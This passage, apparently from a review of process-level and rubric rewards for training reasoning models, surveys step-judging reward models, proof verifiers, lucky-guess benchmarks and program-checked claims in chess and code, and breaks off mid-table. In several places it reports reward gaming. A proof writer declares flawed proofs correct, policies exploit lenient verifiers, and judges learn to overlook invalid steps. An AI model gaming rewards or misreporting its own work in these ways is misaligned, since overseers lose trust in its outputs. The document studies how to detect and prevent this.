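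The human grades also allow a comparison that does not depend on Gemini. The published agreement rates imply that annotators rejected the reasoning in about 155 of the outcome-trained model's 404 correct answers (38%) and 149 of the rubric-trained model's 455 (33%). The rubric-trained model produced 23% more sound solutions from the same number of attempts, which is a real gain but far less dramatic than a 71% fall in Miracle Steps. The 71% figure also excludes false positives to which Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, and a rubric reward cannot correct those.

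The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from rubrics. Gemini wrote them and marked the training examples, so the judge may have improved mainly by learning from a much stronger model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a control without rubrics would have been too expensive, because scoring every step would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem. But having Gemini mark the same whole solutions without a rubric would have cost about as much as marking them with one. The judge also stayed fixed during training, so it could have become less reliable as the policy changed.

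### Lucky guesses in science and engineering

A reward for sound reasoning needs a judge that can recognise unsound reasoning behind a correct answer. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the training method of the same name, tests this ability with a benchmark of university-level problems. In one of its examples, a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2π*r*, and gets 4π, which is also the area.

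The team began with more than 7 million problems from textbooks and exams. They kept a problem only if it had a checkable answer and at least one of three leading models reached that answer, then had various models solve the problems that were left. GPT-OSS-120B graded each solution eight times, and the team kept only the solutions that received mixed verdicts. Eighteen experts then labelled the remaining 2,530 problem-solution pairs for whether the answer was right and whether the whole derivation was sound.

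The table gives the percentages of final answers and whole solutions that each verifier classified correctly, and the percentage of lucky guesses it caught.

| Verifier | Final answer | Whole solution | Lucky guesses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 |
| xVerify-9B-C | 84.9 | 72.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 75.2 | 22.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 79.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 | 45.9 |

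CompassVerifier and xVerify are specialised models that compare a final answer with the reference, so they pass most lucky guesses. General models that reason about the whole solution do better. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the best verifier on whole solutions, at 88.6%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.9%, partly because the team had removed every solution on which that model was always right or always wrong.

Wang and colleagues report that 17% of the responses they collected were lucky guesses. Their published scores are consistent with 429 lucky guesses among 2,527 graded solutions, also 17%, so the figure probably describes this deliberately difficult set rather than the models' ordinary output.

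The training reward was 1 only if the answer was correct and the verifier also approved the derivation, and 0 otherwise. (FAPO instead gives a reduced reward to flawed chains with correct answers.) With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, Qwen3-8B-Base trained on this combined reward averaged 41.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.1% when the same verifier checked only answers. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 47.1% and 43.2%, respectively. It gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025, but fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge.

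The gains depended on the verifier. When GPT-OSS-20B checked the derivations, the 14B model scored 30.4% on AIME 2024 and 21.5% on AIME 2025, almost the same as with the larger verifier's answer-only reward (28.9% and 21.6%). It also kept its score on SuperGPQA. Across five verifiers, a verifier's accuracy at grading whole solutions closely predicted the trained model's average score (*R*² above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). But a better verifier is usually better at checking answers too, so the correlation does not isolate the benefit of catching lucky guesses. The seven benchmarks grade final answers, so they show that the process check helped models find correct answers, but not that it made the derivations sounder.

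### Proofs have no answer to match

When a problem asks for a proof of a stated theorem, the conclusion is already in the question, so a grader has to read the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade arguments this way, then used it as the reward for a second model that writes proofs.

"DeepSeekMath-V2: Towards Self-Verifiable Mathematical Reasoning" describes a verifier trained to grade whole proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote and revised proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally correct one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then give a score *s′*. Its reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score.

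This reward has the same weakness as a reward for the correct label in a classification task. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earns full reward even if the error it describes does not exist. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a meta-verifier to do the same. It checks whether the reported problems are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

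$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise, and *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's grade from 0 to 1. A correct score supported by an invented error can now earn nothing.

The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier rated that quality, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from it. Independent grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

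### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a proof writer. They found that when it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. So they rewarded the assessment as well:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big[\,0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\big]$$

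Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the writer gives itself, and *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the grade for the writer's own analysis. The table covers cases where the format is right and the analysis gets full marks, which would rarely happen if the writer falsely claimed the proof was correct.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
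| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a proof has failed, the writer gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming the proof is correct. Suppose a proof is either perfect or worthless, and the writer thinks it has probability *c* of being perfect. Claiming full marks has an expected reward of *c*, and admitting failure has an expected reward of 0.76*c* + 0.24(1 − *c*), so claiming full marks is better only when *c* is above one half. The writer still gets the largest reward by fixing the errors before submitting the proof, which is the behaviour the researchers wanted.

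As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labelled examples. The team automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every criticism. If enough valid criticisms supported the lowest score, the proof got that score. If there were no valid criticisms, it got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labels. In spot checks, the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, proofs that contain it can enter the training data as correct.

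The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts, rather than the verifier, graded these proofs. The results depended on a great deal of computation after training. The system started with 64 proofs per problem, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The results show that a model can learn to write excellent proofs with a learned verifier as its reward, but not how much of the performance came from the reward and how much from the search.

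### Marking schemes for individual proofs

DeepSeek's verifier used the same general instructions for every proof. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a separate marking scheme for each problem, as the Rubric Reward Model does. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7. In one example, a student earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it eventually repeats. The scheme also lists claims that earn nothing and flaws that cap the total.

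Partial credit gives GRPO a signal even when no attempt is perfect. Qu and colleagues also removed the easiest problems and those the starting model never solved. With 16 attempts per problem, only 2% to 3% of the remaining problems had no successful attempt.

The resulting model has just 4 billion parameters. It scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem. This put it close to Gemini 3 Pro. Reinforcement learning was only part of its training, though. The model had first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2.

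Grading proofs is hard even with a marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the grade by a known number of points. Two experts gave the same grade to 58% of the 48 resulting proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements most, was 0.76, where 1 means identical grades and 0 means chance agreement. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that closely.

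The set is small, and planted errors may differ from those a policy makes in training. Even careful human grades contain noise, and a reward based on a model's grades will usually contain more. Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading by having a model write an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7, rate how fair each argument was, and spend more effort on the promising ones. This raised the kappa by 26% over ProofGrader, an earlier method. But it takes many model calls per proof, which adds up to a lot of compute when training produces thousands of proofs at a time.

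### A gold medal and a shared blind spot

The most recent successor to DeepSeekMath-V2 is NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra with a similar reward, but dropped the self-assessment term and kept only the proof score. They trained on problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

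The team tested the trained model on 30 olympiad problems, having it write, check and revise its own proofs. Three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the selected proofs, which received 180 out of 210 points, compared with 162 for the original model. At the IMO, a system that combined three versions of Nemotron scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Official graders gave full marks on four problems and 1 point on each of the other two. The self-assessment reward was therefore not essential for this kind of system, which checks each proof in separate calls, but it may still help a model that has to judge its own work in a single response.

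The system accepted a proof only if it received perfect scores from all 16 checks by two trained versions of the model. Moshkov and colleagues compared this rule with looser ones on 300 proofs, using the jury's grades as the standard. The last column shows *J*, the strength of the training signal, defined earlier as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

| Verifier and rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | *J* |
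|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.46 |
| Two trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 0.44 |
| Two trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 0.24 |
| Two trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 0.18 |

The strict rule suits a search, because accepting a flawed proof ends the work on that problem, while rejecting a correct one only delays it. As a training reward, the rule would give a much weaker signal if its errors were random. But a policy can learn to exploit a lenient verifier, so a higher *J* is not always better. The team chose these proofs for their difficulty, and error rates on ordinary proofs could be quite different.

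Unanimous approval did not guarantee that a proof was correct. One accepted proof wrongly assumed that the columns of a grid could be swapped without affecting the result. A counterexample disproved the conclusion, but all three versions of Nemotron gave the proof full marks in every check.

The IMO results showed a similar failure across models from different companies. Nemotron's own checks scored the submissions at about 32 points, as did the jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude that graded them afterwards, but official graders gave 30. Both sets of models gave too much credit to the same two proofs. Adding judges from other developers is therefore not a reliable defence, because if one model rewards a policy for a persuasive but invalid step, that step may persuade the others too. A proof written in a formal language avoids this problem because a program can check every step.

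## Learned models that judge each step

Models write most of their reasoning in ordinary language, which proof checkers can't verify. A rubric judge can grade a chain of such reasoning, but it gives the whole chain one score. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, so it can also show where an argument went wrong. Its quality depends mainly on its training labels, and one of the most common kinds of label often misses the same unsound chains as a binary reward does.

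### Building a PRM

Developers first have to decide what counts as a step. They usually split the text at line breaks, but some models put every equation in its own paragraph while others put several deductions in one. To build *ProcessBench*, a test of step judging, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model redo the paragraph breaks and discarded the few solutions whose final answers changed in the process.

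Each step needs a label, usually 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. Labelling often stops at the first error, because the steps after it are hard to classify. For example, if a solution finds *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, the next line may apply algebra correctly to the wrong number.

The PRM itself is usually a language model that outputs a single number at the end of each step instead of predicting the next word. This number, *p<sub>i</sub>*, is its estimate of the probability that step *i* is valid. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label, training minimises the cross-entropy

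$$L = -\sum_i \Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum if the step is valid and 2.30 if it is invalid, so confident mistakes add the most.

To rank whole solutions, developers have to reduce the step scores to one number. Suppose a PRM gives these scores to a solution that cancels digits:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| We need to reduce 16/64 | 0.95 |
| The digit 6 appears on the top and the bottom | 0.90 |
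| Cancelling it leaves 1/4 | 0.30 |
| The answer is 1/4 | 0.90 |

The product of the scores is 0.23, the minimum is 0.30 and the last score is 0.90. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given the steps before it, the product estimates the chance that the whole chain is sound. But it also penalises length, since 20 steps that each score 0.97 have a product of only 0.54. The minimum avoids this, but it doesn't distinguish a chain with one bad step from a chain with five. In this example, the last score doesn't reflect the bad step.

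*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, where a step is labeled by whether a model can reach the right answer from it. Such a PRM predicts success, and its last prediction uses the most information. For PRMs trained on labels from people or from a judge model, the product and the minimum of the step scores worked better. But the comparison measured how often each rule picked a correct answer, and a PRM used only for its last score is close to an outcome reward.

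### Two early experiments

The 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer errors but different rates of faulty reasoning. They also trained two reward models on grade-school word problems. One learned from 9,856 labelled steps, which came from annotators marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The other learned only from whether final answers were right. They then sampled 96 solutions per problem from the model that imitated human solutions, and used each reward model to choose among them.

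| How they chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The reward model trained on answer labels did nearly as well as the one trained on step labels, apparently because it had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may hold only for problems where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

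The benefit also appeared when training a policy. When training started from a few worked examples, reinforcement learning on final answers produced a model that used faulty reasoning in 12.4% of its correct answers. Using the answer-trained reward model's scores as the reward instead reduced this to 5.5%. Reducing reasoning errors therefore required either step feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

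About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, reported that step labels helped with answers too. It used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, a collection known as PRM800K. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed labelers solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that reached a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, this selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful.

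The finished PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and selected one with the right answer for 78.2% of problems. Scoring each solution by the minimum of its step scores instead of their product gave 77.6%. The PRM beat both majority voting and a reward model trained on answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent exams that the models could not have seen, it scored 72.9%, compared with 61.3% for majority voting and 63.8% for the reward model trained on answers.

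Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the team ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results. Labels for whole solutions also worked better when they came from the large PRM than from an answer key, because checking only the answer passes unsound solutions that happen to get it right. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2022 result to scale. In their data, too, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew.

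*Let's Verify Step by Step* used the PRM only to rank solutions from a fixed model, not to train a policy. For ranking, the PRM has to score only a fixed set of solutions accurately. A reward has to stay accurate as the policy changes to score higher on it, and policies do learn to exploit PRMs. The paper is therefore good evidence that step labels make better judges, but only indirect evidence that step rewards make better policies.

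Since then, reinforcement learning on answers has become routine, and models now work on problems that few people can label. Developers get most step labels from other models, and many newer judges write out their reasoning before they mark a step.

### Finding the first mistake

Choosing among samples tests a PRM only through final answers. ProcessBench tests the step judgments themselves, using 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The judge must name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. If *a* is its accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* its accuracy on sound ones, its score is

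$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

which is low if either is low. On the hardest set of problems, for example, one PRM accepted 95% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7%.

Experts in doctoral-level mathematics supplied the correct labels. Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution on which no three of five experts agreed. This removed about 30% of solutions, even though the experts had reference solutions to work from. The benchmark therefore leaves out many debatable cases, and a judge may do worse on ordinary chains than on the benchmark.

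The labels also show that unsound reasoning behind correct answers becomes more common as problems get harder. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K's word problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. These solutions came from open models from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model tested.

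### Where the labels come from

| Source of labels | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People | Expert time on every step | Disagreement on hard problems |
| Continuations | Many sampled completions per step | Accepts mistakes a model can recover from, and rejects good steps it cannot build on |
| A stronger model | A long reading of each solution | Repeats the stronger model's blind spots |
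| Reference solutions | A written solution to every problem | May reject a valid but different method |

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three of these sources. The last column of the next table shows the average accuracy when each PRM chose among eight solutions per problem.

| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of chosen answers |
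|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A stronger model (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were best for finding errors despite being the fewest. For choosing answers, the order of the last three rows is reversed. That test counts a solution that reaches the right answer by luck as a success, so it doesn't penalise a PRM for failing to recognise one. None of the four did better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Only the two middle rows use the same solutions, so human labels may have been better at finding errors partly because of which solutions people labelled.

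The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels does worst on flawed solutions that reach a correct answer, which are the cases for which a developer would want a process reward. In the published scores for the three harder parts of ProcessBench, it located the error in about 10% of all flawed solutions, but in only 5% of those with a correct answer. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38% and 37%, respectively.

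The labeling method explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues labeled a step valid if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. If a model can recover from a mistake one time in five, this method labels the mistake valid 83% of the time. If the model can finish from a valid step only one time in ten, the method labels that step invalid 43% of the time. Requiring more successes would catch more mistakes but reject more valid steps, and in their experiments it made the PRM worse on both tests.

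The remedy was to keep a solution only if the continuations and a judge model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on it matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. A larger run with the same filter produced a 7B PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored only 61.2 when used directly on the benchmark, so filtering can produce a PRM that outperforms the judge used to filter its data. In the harder sets, the PRM still missed over 40% of the errors in solutions that reached correct answers.

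Developers can also use fewer continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, does this by looking only for the first error. It samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If some succeed, the error must come later, and if none do, it must come earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the error in a 16-step solution after four tests. With eight continuations per test, that takes 32 continuations, compared with 128 for testing every step. The labels are still noisy, which *SCAN* (2025) tries to address by treating them as unreliable during training.

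If a problem comes with a worked solution, a model may be able to label the steps of an attempt in one pass. In *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), a model matches each step to the relevant lines of the reference, explains the comparison and then marks the step. This used less than half as many tokens as labelling by tree search, a form of continuation sampling. The accuracy gains were small. When Llama 3 8B wrote 256 solutions per problem, weighting the vote by the resulting PRM's scores gave 32.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 31.2% for an outcome reward model and 30.5% for a plain vote. Rizvi and colleagues tested only clean reference solutions, so the effect of faulty ones is unknown.

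### Judges that reason first

An ordinary PRM has to score each step as soon as it has read it. A generative judge writes an analysis first, so it can redo a calculation or look for a counterexample before scoring. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, compared the two approaches using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Without special training, the model scored 47.5 on ProcessBench when it marked the steps directly and 63.8 when it reasoned first. Reasoning first took roughly 1,800 tokens per solution, compared with 50 for direct marking.

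Most generative judges learn from analyses written by a strong reasoning model. GenPRM (2025) filtered these analyses using continuations, and ThinkPRM kept only those whose step marks agreed with human labels. The September paper's method, TIPS, needs neither continuations nor human labels, because it rewards the judge only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. GRPO then reinforces the judge's whole response, including its step marks.

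| Judge | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (scores only) | Continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | People and a stronger model | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | Continuations and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Right or wrong answers for 3,200 solutions | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

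TIPS gained 25 points from labels that took almost no effort to produce. This is surprising because *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from the same month, found that a PRM trained on automatically generated step labels did very badly on ProcessBench and that real step annotations remained important. One likely reason is that TIPS builds on a model that can already check a step in writing. When the judge output only marks, with no analysis, training improved its F1 by just 0.7 points. The gain did not come from becoming better at mathematics, since ordinary RLVR on problem solving left Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score almost unchanged, at 62.8, while TIPS raised it to 77.7.

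The paper supports the method with an inequality from information theory. Let *D* be whether the answer is right, *Y* the true step labels, *Z* the judge's analysis, and *R* what the model can tell before it starts to reason. If the judge's prediction is wrong with probability *P<sub>e</sub>*, then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the analysis contains about the step labels. The terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the outcome, a penalty for the judge's errors, and the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once every step label is known. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin flip (1 bit), the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty. The analysis must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the step labels. This is a modest guarantee, because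 specifying the position of the first error in a ten-step solution can take over 3 bits. The inequality also covers only the analysis, so the marks that follow it could still be wrong.

Each term corresponds to a way for the method to fail. If surface cues reveal the outcome, the judge can predict it without checking the steps, and if training doesn't make its predictions more accurate, the guarantee is vacuous. The method also weakens when the validity of the steps does not determine the outcome. For instance, an agent can fail because it omitted a necessary action, even if none of the steps it took was wrong. On a test with agents, TIPS improved average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. The paper adds a fourth condition, which is that the model is too weak to check steps in writing. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's predictions of the outcome kept improving,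 but its step marks improved at first and then got worse.

Lucky solutions, which reach the correct answer despite an invalid step, also make the outcome a less reliable sign of whether the steps are valid. A judge that spots the invalid step and predicts that the answer is wrong loses the reward, which encourages it to overlook such steps. The overall F1 does not show how often this happens.

Two annotators also read the trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct judge's feedback on 60 solutions. The judge found the first error in 47 of them but explained it accurately in only 38. Some of its correct marks therefore came with wrong explanations, the same fault that label-only training produced in classifiers. Training improved the marking but barely helped with choosing answers. The thinking version picked the right solution out of eight 73.3% of the time, up from 72.8% before training. The experiments did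 not use the marks to train a policy.

### Logic and evidence in search

When a model answers questions by searching documents, a step can follow logically from earlier steps but have no support in the documents the model found. PRMs for mathematics do not check for this support. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested a mathematics PRM and a general-purpose one. Both chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew, and often did worse than a majority vote, because they gave high scores to plausible but made-up claims.

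PRO-Step, released at the end of August 2026, uses a generative judge with 8 billion parameters that checks both logic and evidence. The open model QwQ-32B labelled the judge's training data, about 110,000 steps from questions that take several searches to answer. A step is labelled bad unless it makes a verifiable contribution, and any claim missing from the retrieved documents counts as invented, even if it is true. Labelling continues after an error, unlike in most PRM data, because a model can recover from a failed search by trying a different query.

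Kim and colleagues use the judge to build training examples instead of as a direct reward. They grow a tree of possible next steps and give each step *s* the value

$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + 0.3\,\hat{r}(s)$$

where *r̂*(*s*) is the judge's mark, 0 or 1, and *Q̄*(*s*) averages the results further down the tree, which combine the quality of final answers with the judge's marks on later steps. The policy then learns to prefer the better of two alternative steps through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on such pairs without a separate reward. The small weight of 0.3 lets the mark decide between steps with similar results, but not outweigh a much better answer.

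Across five question-answering benchmarks, a 7B policy trained this way gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% when trained without the judge. The reasoning improved more. On 1,500 questions, the number of correct answers rose from 447 to 474, while the share of those answers with a flawed earlier step fell from 40.3% to 26.8%. The number of correct answers without a flawed earlier step therefore rose by 30%, from about 267 to 347.

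QwQ-32B identified the flawed steps in that comparison too, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to its standards. Claude Opus 4.7 re-marked 500 steps under the same rules, and its labels matched QwQ-32B's on 91% of answers and 77% of searches. They matched on only 56% of the steps that contained only reasoning, barely better than chance, so QwQ-32B's labels are more reliable for evidence than for logic. A rival method, ReasonRAG, scores steps only by the final answers they lead to. Its rate of flawed steps was even lower, at 21.6%, but it answered fewer questions correctly, and the difference in rates could be due to chance.

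The accuracy gain is also less certain than the significance tests suggest, because they account for variation between questions but not between training runs. When Kim and colleagues raised the weight of the judge's score from 0.3 to 0.5, accuracy fell to 31.4%, below the version with no judge, and at a weight of 1 it rose again to 33.4%. These irregular changes may mean that accuracy would vary between repeated runs by about as much as the judge appeared to raise it.

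## Steps checked by a program

A judge model can pass a step in one run and fail it in the next, or accept an invented fact because it sounds plausible. A program that recalculates 12 × 7 avoids both problems, but it has to find the claim first, and programs can't reliably interpret claims written in ordinary prose. Several research groups therefore train models to state intermediate claims in a fixed form, so that a short program can extract and test each one.

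### Checking a chess player's analysis

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this approach verifiable process supervision in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They tested it mainly on chess, where some claims can be checked against the rules and a strong engine can estimate the rest. The model reads a position, discusses a few candidate moves and names the best one.

The researchers first trained the model on 10,000 sample analyses, built from a database of positions that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had already evaluated. Each sample discusses the three best moves in the same fixed wording, covering whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how many pawns the advantage is worth, how likely the player is to win, and how the game will probably continue. This stage mainly teaches the model the format, including where to put its claims, and reinforcement learning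 then trains it to make those claims true.

In that second stage, a program finds the claims by their wording and scores each from 0 to 1. Claims about captures and checks are simply right or wrong. For a number that differs from Stockfish's by *d*, the score is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le \delta \\ 1 - \dfrac{d-\delta}{\Delta-\delta} & \text{if } \delta < d \le \Delta \\ 0 & \text{if } d > \Delta \end{cases}$$

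For win rates, δ is 0.1 percentage points and Δ is 10. If the model gives a move an 87% chance of winning and Stockfish gives it 83%, the claim scores 1 − 3.9/9.9, or 0.61. A missing claim scores 0. Another check, which doesn't require an engine, is whether the model chose the move it gave the highest win rate.

The reward adds these scores to a format reward and a reward for the move:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \sum_k w_k r_k$$

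*R*<sub>move</sub> is another network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, so this outcome reward can take more than two values. The weights *w<sub>k</sub>* add up to 1 and change during training. Each *w<sub>k</sub>* is proportional to exp((1 − μ<sub>*k*</sub>)/*T*), where μ<sub>*k*</sub> is a running average of the model's score on component *k*. A lower *T* concentrates the weight on the components on which the model scores lowest. A minimum weight of 0.05 keeps any component from dropping out.

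All seven components started with a weight of about 0.14. The model soon learned to recognise checks, and the weight of that component fell to the minimum within 20 training steps. Predicting the continuation was hardest. Its weight rose to 0.24, but its average score in training stayed below 0.05. Changing the weights helped most when the model had first been trained on a million sample analyses instead of 10,000, where it made the win-rate error 15% lower than with fixed weights.

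### What happens to claims that earn nothing

The table compares three stages or kinds of training. The last column shows how often the model chose the move that its own analysis rated highest.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average win-rate error | Choice matches analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Then move reward only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
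| Then move reward and checks | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Then move reward only | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| Then move reward and checks | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis much worse. Kim and colleagues report that win-rate error rose by up to 112% and consistency fell by up to 69%. With the checks, the models found the best move just as often, and their win-rate errors were up to 30% lower than before reinforcement learning.

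Part of the deterioration comes from missing win rates, each of which the evaluation counts as an error of 100 points. Models trained only on moves often left win rates out or gave nearly the same one to every move. A 4-billion-parameter version had an average error of 100 points and a consistency of zero, which is what a model would score if it never stated a win rate. The moderation models whose explanations shrank to a bare verdict had behaved similarly. Qwen3-8B also began to analyse the same move repeatedly, so the average number of different moves it considered fell from 2.2 to 1.6. With the checks, the average rose to 3.1.

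Even the best analyses were inaccurate. Their win-rate estimates were off by an average of 22 points, more than twice the error at which the reward reaches zero, and only 38% of their predicted continuation moves matched Stockfish's.

The researchers also tried replacing the checks with ratings from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Two other models then rated the resulting explanations at 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 when training used the checks. The instructions for these two judges favour explicit win rates and continuations, which the fixed format always includes, so the format may account for some of this gap. The difference in training time is clearer. The GPT-4o-mini ratings made training about 25% slower, while the checks added about 3% because Stockfish had already analysed every position.

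The same method works on grade-school mathematics, where a program recalculates each sum in the chain and checks that the final answer matches the chain's conclusion. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, answer-only training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.6% to 76.0%. The share of correct sums barely changed, from 63.8% to 65.8%, and the share of final answers that matched the chain's conclusion fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Adding the checks raised these shares to 90.5% and 88.9%, with accuracy at 76.3%.

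A step can be arithmetically correct but wrong for the problem. If a problem asks for the cost of three pens at £4 each and the chain includes 3 + 4 = 7, the step passes the arithmetic check. Only the answer reward penalises the mistake, and it won't if a later error happens to restore the right total.

### Comparing predicted values with a real run

Programs are easier to check, because running one reveals every intermediate value. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what Python code does without running it. A second model inserts print statements after important assignments. At each print statement, the model being trained writes some reasoning and then predicts the printed value. The training program compares this prediction with the output of a real run.

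Take these three lines, where the percent sign means the remainder after division:

```
a = 11 % 4
b = a * a
c = b % 5
```

Dividing 11 by 4 gives 2 with a remainder of 3. Suppose one chain uses the remainder and another uses the 2 by mistake.

| Printed value | Real run | First chain | Second chain |
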